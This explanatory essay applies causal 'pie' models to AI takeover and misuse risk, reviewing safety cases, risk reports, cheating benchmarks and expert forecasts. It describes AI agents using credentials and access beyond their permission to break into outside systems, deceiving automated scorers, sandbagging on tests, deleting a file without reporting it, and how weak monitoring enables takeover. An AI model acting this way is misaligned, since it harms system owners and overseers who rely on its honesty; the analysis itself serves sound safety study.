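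Cotra prioritizes the agents' motives because she doubts that the other remedies will last. She told Axios that focusing only on secure test environments is a "losing battle", since agents with the same motives will be much more capable in six months. The July 6 repair supports her view, but it patched only one service, and complete isolation would be much harder to defeat.

All these people could be right about their own slice, like the farmers who blamed genes or corn for the yellow shanks.

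### What was missing for a takeover?

The sudden-takeover pie requires skills, a motive, access, failed oversight and failed defences. The agents had a good deal of access they shouldn't have had, and OpenAI's oversight failed for more than a week. Their skills were impressive but far from enough to take over the world, and by July 13 they had not even found a general way to fool the scorer.

The agents' motive was also too narrow. They wanted to pass a test, and the investigators found no plan to gain lasting power. They did collect power to help them pass. In the motive analysis, 66 of the 100 agents had a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials. Many also helped the group to their own disadvantage, and some ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing. But they seldom tried to hide from people, and almost always tried to deceive the automatic scorer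 instead. Of all the agents in the transcripts, only three to six considered alerting a human, and none did.

Hugging Face eventually noticed the intruding agents and shut them out, so defences outside OpenAI did work. However, 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* reports that on July 19, agents in a separate test found keys that the first group had left behind and used them to gain administrator access to some of OpenAI's own systems.

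In a personal assessment that she stresses is not METR's, Cotra says she feels that the incident is more than half of the way from the cheating on tests that researchers knew of six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She thinks that by early 2027 leading agents will probably be able to set up a hidden rogue deployment inside an AI company. If they were also motivated to keep it going, they could recruit newer models and weaken the company's monitoring while the company handed them more of its work. Governments and armies might also come to depend on the same systems. Her forecast for early 2027 covers only the ability to set up the deployment.

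*What Makes a Warning Shot?* is more sceptical and argues that little about the hack was new. It appeared before the investigators published their findings on how many agents had cooperated, which surprised even Cotra. But its point fits the pie model well. Researchers already knew that models cheat on tests, that they can hack, and that people leave credentials in public view, but they had not seen all of these together on such a scale.

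Cotra's "half of the way" is hard to express as a causal pie, because counting the components already present doesn't show how close a disaster is. If four of five are present, the fifth might arrive next month or never. Her comparison is more useful as a claim that several components of a takeover grew quickly and at the same time. The weakest part of her forecast is that the motive will grow too, from passing a test to keeping power, since nothing the agents did in July shows that they wanted to survive beyond the test.

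### The same attack with a human behind it

If an OpenAI employee had secretly directed the same agents in the same test environment, the motive would have come from a person, but the other four causes could have stayed the same. The agents would have had the same abilities, the filters would still have been off, nobody would have been reading the agents' reasoning, and the same flaws would have let them out. Better monitoring or isolation would have blocked both versions of the break-in. Replacing the impossible tasks would have blocked only the original, because the employee's motive would not have depended on the agents failing.

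An outsider's pie would look different. With a copy of a similar model on their own computers, attackers would have no test environment to escape and no OpenAI monitoring to avoid. With I for human intent, L for the local copy and H for Hugging Face's own weaknesses, including the exposed credentials, the pie becomes

Break-in = CILHU₉.

Only capability and some of the weaknesses in the defences would also contribute to an attack by the outsider. Fixing OpenAI's shared service would not help against the outsider, but revoking the credentials and repairing Hugging Face's servers would help against both the outsider and the original agents.

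OpenAI expects human attackers to copy the method and considers this a credible near-term threat to businesses. Such attackers could also choose a worse goal. In July, one agent asked the others whether it could email a researcher to request access to some data, and another vetoed the idea because it looked like social engineering (tricking people into giving access). An attacker able to retrain the model could try to train it not to raise such objections.

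## Which component do safety arguments say is missing today?

No AI takeover has happened, so every takeover pie must so far have lacked at least one slice. Before releasing a stronger model, a developer should be able to say which slice is still missing. This is roughly the purpose of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) notes three common kinds of argument. Each is a case that a different slice of the sudden-takeover pie is missing.

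| Argument | What the developer claims | Missing slice |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model lacks the dangerous capability | Skills (S) |
| Control | Safeguards would prevent the harm even if the model had the capability | Access (A) or failed oversight (O) |
| Alignment | The model is unlikely to attempt the harm | Motive (M) |

The developer needs a missing slice for every pie. For the three takeover pies, with a prime marking an absence and the unknown slices left out, safety requires

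(S′ + M′ + A′ + O′ + D′)(W′ + T′ + F′ + M′)(W′ + T′ + F′ + N′).

Showing that no AI has the skills to seize power satisfies only the first bracket. Showing that an AI's goals can be trusted satisfies the first two but not the third, where dependence (N) replaces the motive. If there is a fourth pie that nobody has thought of, the disaster could happen even if all three brackets hold. A safety case therefore also has to show that the list of pies is complete, which is very hard.

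### Could Gemini scheme?

In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind published an inability argument for the model Gemini 2.5 Pro. They argued that it could not cause severe harm by "scheming", which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. A misaligned AI would need two abilities to do that, they claimed: situational awareness, or an understanding of what it is and where it is running, and stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans. With S₁ for stealth and S₂ for situational awareness,

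Harm from scheming = MS₁S₂U₁₀.

DeepMind's tests suggested that the model lacked at least one of the two abilities. If so, a component of the sufficient cause is missing whatever the model's goals are, and DeepMind does not have to show that those goals are safe, which would be harder.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, spent about four person-months looking for ways DeepMind's argument could fail. They praised it as unusually explicit, but doubted that severe harm requires as much stealth as DeepMind assumed. DeepMind had based that assumption on its experience with employees, where ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging the company. The reviewers cited two accidents that caused large losses without any stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company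 CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, but CrowdStrike's was well above it. The accidents show that a single approved change can do enormous harm before anyone reacts, so a misaligned AI with the same access might have to hide its intentions only once. They don't show that a saboteur would escape notice, because neither company meant to do damage.

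How much stealth an AI needs also depends on how closely it is monitored. The agents that broke into Hugging Face seldom tried to hide from people, and they succeeded partly because nobody was monitoring their reasoning. DeepMind's inability argument therefore depends on good oversight, and the reviewers complained that DeepMind had not specified what that oversight was.

They also found pathways that need neither ability. One is ordinary unreliability. With B for a serious blunder by the AI, the wider list of pies is at least

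Severe harm = MS₁S₂U₁₀ + BAOU₁₁,

and tests of stealth and situational awareness are irrelevant to the second pie. In fairness to DeepMind, its researchers seem to have meant their argument to cover only misalignment, and the reviewers could not tell whether the company had used it to decide on any deployment. It could be a sound argument about scheming without being a sufficient reason to deploy the model.

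In a slower pathway, staff may rely too much on a model and let their safety systems weaken, or a misaligned model may weaken them deliberately. A later model then exploits the weakness. If the cause is over-reliance, the earlier model needs no stealth, situational awareness or bad intentions. It still helps to produce the failed oversight that is one component of the sufficient cause of the later catastrophe, much as the old head injury contributed to a fall many years later. Anyone who assesses one model at a time could easily miss this connection.

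The reviewers thought the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini did badly on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it would lack the same abilities in real use. DeepMind had not ruled out "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance. This is a particular problem when testing situational awareness, because a model with a lot of it might recognise the test and fail on purpose.

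The argument also holds only for a limited time. Situational awareness and some of the abilities behind stealth make an AI product more useful, so developers are working to build the capabilities that DeepMind said were missing. The reviewers wanted DeepMind to state which observations would make the argument invalid.

### Why METR agreed with Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) combines all three kinds of argument. The eight claims in its misalignment section fit the pie model fairly well.

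| Anthropic's claim | Role in the argument |
|---|---|
| 1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Inability |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Alignment |
| 3. Unknown severe misalignment that affects a model everywhere is very unlikely | Alignment |
| 4. Expected harm from unknown severe misalignment that appears only in some contexts is low | Alignment |
| 5. Safeguards are likely to mitigate catastrophic harm from the misalignment in claims 2 and 4 | Control |
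| 6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to mitigate it if unknown misalignment affects a model everywhere | Control |
| 7. The threat modelling is sufficient | No pie is missing |
| 8. The risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | A separate pathway, in which somebody plants the goal |

Anthropic's safeguards are weakest in the case where they would matter most. If Anthropic is wrong about claim 3, its model is misaligned everywhere without anyone knowing, and Anthropic considers its safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe in that case.

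Anthropic concluded that the overall risk was low. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) had called it "very low, but not fully negligible" for the models of summer 2025. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the rating changed from "very low" to "low" in August.

In METR's October assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tended to agree that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring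 was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

In the sudden-takeover pie, METR was therefore confident mostly that S, the necessary skill, was missing. The motive, the access and the failure of oversight might all be present already, and nobody outside Anthropic can show otherwise. If they are, only defences outside the company would stand in the way of a new model with enough skill, even if nobody made any further mistake. Arguments based on inability get weaker as models become more capable. Arguments based on control or alignment could in principle still hold, although more capable models may also be harder to monitor.

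In its May 2026 review of Anthropic's claims about AI that automates research and development (R&D), METR agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low. It thought Anthropic's own evidence was inadequate and relied instead on later signs that the model could not automate this work.

Such signs are becoming harder to find. In June 2026, METR evaluated Claude Mythos 5, a more capable model, on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on what the model could do. METR thought Mythos 5 probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, but that judgment is much less reassuring than a test the model had failed. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR still considered the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models low, but found it plausible that those models had already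 crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The evidence for the other slices has not clearly improved in the meantime. In its March 2026 review, METR warned that Opus 4.6 might have recognised some of Anthropic's alignment tests. METR also said that weeks of public use without a major incident had made it more confident that the risk was very low.

Anthropic's more recent record is less clean. In July it reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines a later test by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. All these tests ran with the usual cyber safeguards off, so they are better evidence about the models' motives than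 about how well Anthropic's safeguards work in ordinary use. Controls were missing in at least one case. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists, among the matters the company disclosed, an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources.

### Is cheating a step towards seeking power?

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan began publishing its own tests of how often AI agents cheat. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an agent counts as cheating if it tampers with the scorer, reaches a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it. The rates below come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and, for the Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 models,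 from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
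| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Cheating rates among Google's models alone range from 8 to almost 63 percent, so cheating is not a fixed property of advanced AI. The rate also depends on the test. In July, the AI Security Institute tested five leading models on hacking tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

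Cheating falls short of seeking power. An agent that cheats is trying to finish its task and has no obvious use for power afterwards. In Carlsmith's formula, cheating is therefore evidence of weak inhibition (I) but not of ambition (A). Anthropic's diagnosis of its summer incidents fits this. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes them to poor operational security and two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

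Weak inhibition still matters, because an AI that did acquire larger aims would have one less thing holding it back. Many agents already do more than bend a rule. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions, 25 of which combine overreach with deception. Cheating may also spread to other behaviour. InternetUA cites an August Anthropic study in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

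An agent that rarely misbehaves alone may do so more often in a group. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94 percent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and 34 percent did so even when an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat. In networks of 256 agents, the cheating rate was 44 percent for agents with a cheating neighbour and 2 percent for the rest. A developer that tests its agents one at a time could conclude that the motive is nearly absent and then deploy them in teams where it is common.

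A rate of zero would not show that M is missing either, since a model might behave well only because it recognised the test. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that when companies report good results on alignment tests, it is hard to tell whether training only taught the models to game those tests.

### What developers rely on against misuse

*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes a reply to a critic in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the company had seen and blocked potential attempts to misuse its models for biological weapons. If he is right, the intent component may already be present. Developers can't remove a stranger's wish to cause mass harm, so they depend mainly on three other measures.

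| Measure | Slice it removes | How the slice can return |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses dangerous requests | Help from the AI (H) | Someone gets around the refusals |
| The company filters requests and monitors accounts | Failed oversight (O) | The filters or the monitoring have a gap |
| Only selected users get the model | Access through the developer's service (C) | The company releases it more widely, or a selected user abuses it |

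Outsiders can easily test a model's refusals. Gray Swan measures how often a single attempt to get around a model's safeguards succeeds. For help with biological weapons, the rate is 2.9 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2 percent for Gemini 4 Neon. For chemical weapons, it is 1.4 and 5.7 percent. These rates are low, but attackers can keep trying. If attempts were independent, an attacker seeking help with biological weapons would have an even chance of at least one success after about 24 tries on Astra or 11 on Neon. The trials with novices suggest that the attacker would still need laboratory skill and materials to make a working weapon.

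Refusals need monitoring behind them. Each failed attempt gives the company a chance to notice the user and close the account, if the monitoring works. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the company's classifiers (software that screens for dangerous content). As a result, Anthropic worsened its past risk rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons. During those months, the company would have listed working classifiers among its protections and been partly wrong.

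Restricted release can work even when refusals are weak, because most attackers never get access to the model. It is the most expensive measure for the company, and Amodei counts the delayed release of Mythos among Anthropic's costly safety decisions. Selected users may get a model with fewer safeguards, as the AI Security Institute did for its tests. Protection then depends on who those users are and how carefully they work.

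None of the three measures does much about the second misuse pie, in which the attacker runs a local copy of the weights. For that pie, a developer can only argue that the model is not capable enough to help the attacker, that nobody will steal it, or that defences elsewhere will work.

### How much of the reasoning is public?

To check a claim that a component is missing, outsiders need to know which sets of components would be sufficient for a catastrophe. Stelling and colleagues assessed the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies, which explain how the companies manage catastrophic risks, against 65 criteria taken mostly from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent.

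Stelling and colleagues treat modelling how a risk turns into harm, step by step, as one of three parts of risk identification, along with classifying known risks and looking for unknown ones. The median company scored 16 percent on the three together, and a company that copied the best practice found anywhere among the 12 would score only 47 percent. Detailed public risk models therefore seem to be rare, although the scores cover written commitments and some companies may do more in private. The assessment dates from December 2025. Anthropic's August report goes through specific pathways to harm and is considerably more detailed than a framework. But Cotra wrote in September 2026 that no company's public safety claims adequately covered all the important questions about loss of control.

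Most of the 12 companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for unidentified risks, which are the sufficient causes missing from the analysis. Anthropic addresses the problem openly, but in a 186-page report it devotes about nine pages to arguing that its models lack strong covert capabilities and about two to arguing that its threat modelling is sufficient.

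## What changes when probabilities are attached to the components?

A set of pies shows which conditions would be enough for a catastrophe, but not how likely they are to occur together. Estimating that requires a probability for each component. The numbers below are invented, and each pathway has only four components.

| Component | Pathway | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability | Both | 0.5 |
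| Missing defences | Both | 0.4 |
| Misaligned goals | Takeover | 0.2 |
| Failed oversight of the AI | Takeover | 0.5 |
| A capable malicious user | Misuse | 0.4 |
| Failed oversight of users | Misuse | 0.5 |

Suppose the six components are independent, so that the presence of one doesn't make any other more or less likely. Then

Takeover = 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 2 percent,

Misuse = 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 4 percent.

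The chance of at least one catastrophe is 2 + 4 − 0.4 = 5.6 percent, because adding 2 and 4 alone would count the cases with both catastrophes twice. Both happen only if all six components are present, which has a probability of 0.4 percent.

Treating the two pathways as independent means multiplying 2 percent by 4 percent, which gives a probability of 0.08 percent for both, one-fifth of the correct figure. This counts the shared components twice, as if the world had one set of defences against takeover and another against misuse. If one change would remove a component from both pathways, that component should enter the calculation only once.

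Because the two catastrophes share components, one is also evidence about the other. If a misuse catastrophe happens, the dangerous capability must exist and the defences must be missing. Only misaligned goals and failed oversight of the AI remain uncertain, so the probability that the takeover pie is complete rises from 2 to 10 percent.

If the same activity log supports both kinds of oversight, then oversight is one shared component with a probability of 0.5. The probabilities of takeover and misuse remain at 2 and 4 percent, but the chance of both doubles to 0.8 percent. The chance of either falls to 5.2 percent because the two catastrophes coincide more often.

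If the two pathways have probabilities of 2 and 4 percent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is between 4 and 6 percent, however their components are linked. A mistake about which components the pathways share therefore has little effect on that total. A mistake about the probability of a single component can matter more. For example, if misaligned goals had a probability of 0.4 instead of 0.2, takeover would be twice as likely.

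### Estimates for takeover

Carlsmith's 2021 argument is the best-known attempt to attach probabilities to the components using real judgements. He estimates the probability of each premise assuming that the earlier premises are true.

| Premise, in brief | Estimate | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Capable planning systems become possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
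| 3. Avoiding unintended power-seeking is much harder than building systems that merely look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Deployed systems seek power and do enormous damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until it disempowers nearly everyone | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith thought premise 4 might fail because people would see smaller incidents first and respond to them. He gave premise 5 a probability of 40 percent because $1 trillion of damage, roughly six Hurricane Katrinas, falls well short of the disempowerment of humanity. He would have added a percentage point or two to his overall estimate for scenarios that don't fit all six premises. In May 2022 he raised that estimate to more than 10 percent.

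AI progress since 2021 has made the first two premises look much more likely to be true. If both were certain and the other four estimates stayed the same, the product would be about 10 percent.

The overall probability is very sensitive to the values given to the premises. It ranged from about 1 to 40 percent when Carlsmith tried low and high values. His central estimate varied between about 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

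*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes an interactive version of Carlsmith's argument, in which users can enter their own probabilities or those of researchers who reviewed his report in 2022. The reviewers' median estimate of the total risk was 9.15 percent, though a few have no total because they rejected his way of dividing up the problem. A distribution fitted to the reviewers' answers implies that about 10 percent of experts would put the risk above 17 percent, and about 5 percent above 27 percent. The spread measures disagreement among a small group of reviewers, and the true risk could lie outside it.

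Cappelen and colleagues instead start from survival, taking their four survival stories in order and asking how likely each one is if the earlier ones have failed. They compare this to being stranded on an island that two shipping companies might visit. If the first company sends no boat, rescue depends on the second sending one. The chance of that could be much lower than usual if, say, a storm is keeping both companies in port.

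The risk is the product of the four survival stories' chances of failure. For illustration, if each story had an even chance of success once the earlier ones had failed, the risk would be 0.5⁴, or about 6 percent. For the risk to fall to 1 percent, each would need about a 68 percent chance of success. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that ruling out a significant risk requires unreasonable confidence in the survival stories.

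This result is hard to compare with Carlsmith's because it covers thousands of years instead of the period to 2070 and leaves out takeovers that let people flourish. It also includes some misuse, because the first story, a technical plateau, requires that AI never become powerful enough for terrorists to destroy humanity with it.

### Do long chains make disaster look too unlikely?

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies AI alignment, thought Carlsmith's figure was far too low. *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Soares, 2021) gives his own probabilities for the shorter version of the argument in Carlsmith's appendix.

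| Premise, in brief | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| Capable planning systems become possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 85% |
| Avoiding unintended power-seeking is much harder | 35% | 95% |
| Deployed misaligned systems disempower humanity catastrophically | 20% | 95% |
| All three | about 5% | 77% |

Soares's total is about 17 times Carlsmith's. Both used the same three premises, so the number of premises can't explain the gap. Their estimates for the first premise differ by a factor of only 1.3, which accounts for hardly any of it. They mostly disagree about how hard alignment is and whether people would recover from failure.

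Soares also objected to the form of the argument, because he thinks that splitting a prediction into many stages tends to make the overall probability too low. He calls this error the "multi-stage fallacy" and attributes it partly to people's hesitation to give extreme probabilities. Someone who puts every stage at 50 percent gets 12.5 percent from three stages and 1.6 percent from six, even if both versions describe the same events.

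A second reason is that people forget to update on the earlier stages. If the first few come true, the reasoning behind the argument was probably right about something important, so the later stages should look more likely than they do today.

The toy calculation put the probability of failed oversight at 0.5, whatever the AI's goals, but a misaligned AI might try to deceive its monitors. If oversight fails 90 percent of the time when the goals are misaligned and 40 percent of the time when they are not, the average is still 50 percent (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.5). But the takeover pie includes misaligned goals, so the right probability of failed oversight there is 0.9, which raises the risk of takeover from 2 to 3.6 percent. Multiplying is still correct, provided that each probability assumes the earlier components are present.

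Carlsmith had stated his estimates in this conditional form, so Soares's complaint is that he didn't adjust them enough. In his replies, Carlsmith argued that some predictions really do require many separate things, such as the prediction that lightning will strike you while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. For other predictions, he recommended looking for whatever links the stages, such as a very fast takeoff or a civilisation that is generally bad at responding to danger, and making it a separate premise. Some pairs of premises seemed to him barely linked, such as how soon powerful AI arrives and how easy it is to align.

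Soares also proposed considering what survival requires. If humanity needs several things to go right, any one failure is a separate route to disaster. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* calls this a disjunctive model and Carlsmith's, in which every condition must hold for disaster to occur, a conjunctive one. The choice of model can greatly change the estimate. If every probability is 50 percent, the chance of disaster is 12.5 percent when disaster requires three things to go wrong, but 87.5 percent when survival requires three things to go right.

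Carlsmith replied that an argument of the second kind depends mostly on whether survival requires all three things. For example, a mediocre research community might still solve an easy version of the alignment problem. He also doubted that his premises left out most of the danger, because nearly every story of an AI catastrophe includes enormous damage and the disempowerment of humanity. The main exceptions he could think of were cases where people have little incentive to build the systems, or where alignment is easy and people fail anyway.

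Listing routes has the opposite bias. If ten routes to takeover each had an independent 10 percent chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one succeeding would be 65 percent. If all ten instead needed the same capability, which had a 20 percent chance of ever existing, and each route then worked half the time, each would still have a 10 percent chance. But the chance of at least one succeeding could not exceed 20 percent, even with a hundred more routes. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* warns against counting up arguments because most of them share assumptions.

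Soares and his critics are therefore both worried about treating linked events as independent. When events tend to happen together, this mistake makes the probability of a whole chain of conditions look too low and the probability of at least one route from a list look too high. A set of pies contains both chains and lists, so both errors can occur in one calculation, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

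### From attack steps to estimates

Misuse is easier to estimate in one respect, because people have carried out cyberattacks for decades and left records. SaferAI's researchers use those records to estimate their four factors (attackers, attempts, chance of success and damage) for attacks made without AI. Experts then review the figures. To check that reviewers were paying attention, Murray and colleagues gave one of them 12 probabilities, including three they had falsified, and he objected to all three.

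They then estimate how these figures change with AI. Nobody has direct data on this, so they use benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for AI models. They show an expert a hacking task and ask how likely a criminal group would be to complete a particular step if that task were the hardest its AI could solve. The expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they are that the true value lies between those two. The experts then discuss their answers with each other and can revise them.

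The researchers combine the answers in a Bayesian network. This is a diagram in which each node stands for an event or a quantity, and arrows run from each node to those whose probabilities depend on it. A benchmark score might have arrows to several steps of an attack, since a better model could help with all of them. For an attack with steps s₁, s₂ and s₃ and an AI with benchmark score B, the chance of success is

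P(s₁ | B) × P(s₂ | s₁, B) × P(s₃ | s₁, s₂, B),

where the vertical line means "given". The estimate for each step assumes that the attack has got that far, as the reply to Soares requires. If two routes share a step, the network includes it once. In the toy calculation, this is the difference between the correct 5.6 percent for either catastrophe and the 5.9 percent that comes from treating the pathways as independent.

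A computer then draws a value for every factor from the range an expert gave, calculates the total, and repeats this many times. The result is a range of possible risks instead of a single number.

Murray and colleagues applied this to their nine cyberattack scenarios, using the AI capabilities of autumn 2025. AI increased the expected annual damage in seven of the nine, and the proportional rise was largest for amateur email fraud. An AI able to solve every benchmark task would increase the risk further. No single factor of the four explained most of the increase across the scenarios, but the number of attempts per attacker was never the most important.

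The two exceptions were ransomware attacks on large companies and espionage by a leading state, where AI appeared to reduce the risk. This was partly because the estimators thought the tools of the time might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But they also gave narrower ranges for attacks with AI than for the baseline. If a baseline range includes a small chance of very high values, leaving those out lowers the average even when the best guess stays the same. At least some of the apparent reduction therefore comes from how the estimators set their ranges.

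Murray and colleagues used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate most of these estimators. Nine human cybersecurity experts assessed one scenario, ransomware attacks on smaller companies. Each gave about 50 sets of estimates, and one apparently overlooked the baseline and gave a figure three times lower. For the other eight scenarios, the model played five different experts. It also assessed the ransomware scenario, and its probabilities for the steps were similar to the human experts'. The two groups differed much more on quantities such as the number of attackers, and the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the model's.

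The networks also leave out some links and some routes. More criminals would probably attempt an attack that was more likely to succeed, but the models don't connect the number of attackers to the chance of success. A Bayesian network can include a "leak", a small probability that the outcome happens by a route nobody has modelled, the equivalent of a missing pie. Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity. Rare, extreme losses matter most for a catastrophe, and they expect their method to underestimate risk where such losses make up much of the expected damage.

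They advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers and recommend using the results only to make comparisons and to see the direction of change. Some of the falls may come from the width of the estimators' ranges, so even the direction is uncertain for those scenarios.

### How experts estimate biological risk

Researchers have fewer past cases to work from in biology. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) models an epidemic caused deliberately by one person or a very small group. Its six parameters include how many people have the necessary skills, how many would try, and how often an attack would grow into an epidemic. Righetti put the annual risk at 0.15 percent without major help from AI. He estimated that the risk would rise to 1 percent if AI gave many more science graduates the laboratory skills to make a virus as complex as influenza and helped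 attackers plan, assuming no new safeguards. Eleven reviewers' median estimates for the two cases were 0.1 and 0.6 percent.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, by Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 people with strong records in forecasting. They estimated the risk that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, under various assumptions about AI. The experts' medians included these:

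| Assumption | Annual risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI and screening of genetic orders | 0.4% |

The 0.4 percent should be compared with the 1.25 percent above it, because the 1.5 percent comes from a different scenario. On these figures, the safeguards remove about nine-tenths of the increase. They include a requirement to keep the most advanced models' weights private, measures to stop users from getting around refusals, and mandatory screening of customers and orders by companies that make genetic material. In the misuse pies, these safeguards act on access to the model, on oversight and on defences outside the developer. Because the experts judged the measures together, the result doesn't show how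 much each one contributes.

OpenAI's o3 model had matched the top virologists by April 2025, though most participants had thought AI would not do so until after 2030. By their own conditional forecasts, the experts should then have raised their estimates for 2028 to around 1.5 percent.

A later survey found no such rise. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and experts about a similar outcome, with a threshold of 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was again 0.3 percent. This suggests that passing the virology test changed expert opinion much less than the earlier forecasts implied, though the participants were different, so it doesn't prove that anyone was inconsistent.

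Respondents to the same survey predicted the results of the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues before they were known. The median forecast was that 27 percent of novices with AI would complete the three core tasks, but only 5.2 percent did. Virologists expected 40 percent, and people with strong forecasting records expected 16 percent. Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The group's median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent.

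Parry and colleagues also asked what the participants would think if a future trial with better models had different results. If 5 percent of novices with AI succeeded, the median risk was 0.3 percent. It was 0.7 percent if 25 percent succeeded, and 1.3 percent if half did. These answers lie close to a straight line:

Risk ≈ 0.2 percent + 0.02 × the percentage of novices who succeed.

This fits the pie model quite well. The fixed part would cover outbreaks that don't depend on novices with AI, including laboratory accidents and attacks by experts, so five times as many successful novices would only about double the total risk. But the line is only a rough fit to group medians, and individual participants may have reasoned differently.

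The medians also don't show how much the forecasters disagreed. In the first round, the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005 to 1 percent, a 200-fold range. The range narrowed considerably after the forecasters saw the trial results and one another's forecasts. They may have learned something, but people can also move towards a group's opinion when the group is wrong.

### Which results survive the uncertainty?

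Some conclusions from a set of pies don't depend on the exact numbers. The next table shows the original toy calculation with the probability of one component halved at a time.

| Component halved | Takeover | Misuse | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 4% | 5.6% |
| Missing defences | 1% | 2% | 2.8% |
| A capable malicious user | 2% | 2% | 3.8% |
| Misaligned goals | 1% | 4% | 4.8% |

Halving the probability of a shared component halves the chance that at least one of the catastrophes occurs, while halving the probability of a component in only one pathway reduces that chance by less, as long as the other pathway is possible. This follows from the structure of the pathways, so it holds for any probabilities in the table. Working on shared components still may not be the best use of money, since halving the probability of one might cost far more.

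The order of the last two rows is less certain. If the probability of misaligned goals were 0.6 instead of 0.2, the chance of either catastrophe would be 8.8 percent. Halving that probability would reduce the chance to 6.4 percent, while halving the probability of a capable malicious user would reduce it only to 7.4 percent. Whether developers should prioritize alignment or malicious users therefore depends on the probability of misaligned goals. Judging by Carlsmith's and Soares's estimates for alignment, experts disagree about this number by a factor of almost three. A sensitivity analysis, which changes one input at a time to measure the effect on the result, can find such numbers and show where better evidence would be most useful.

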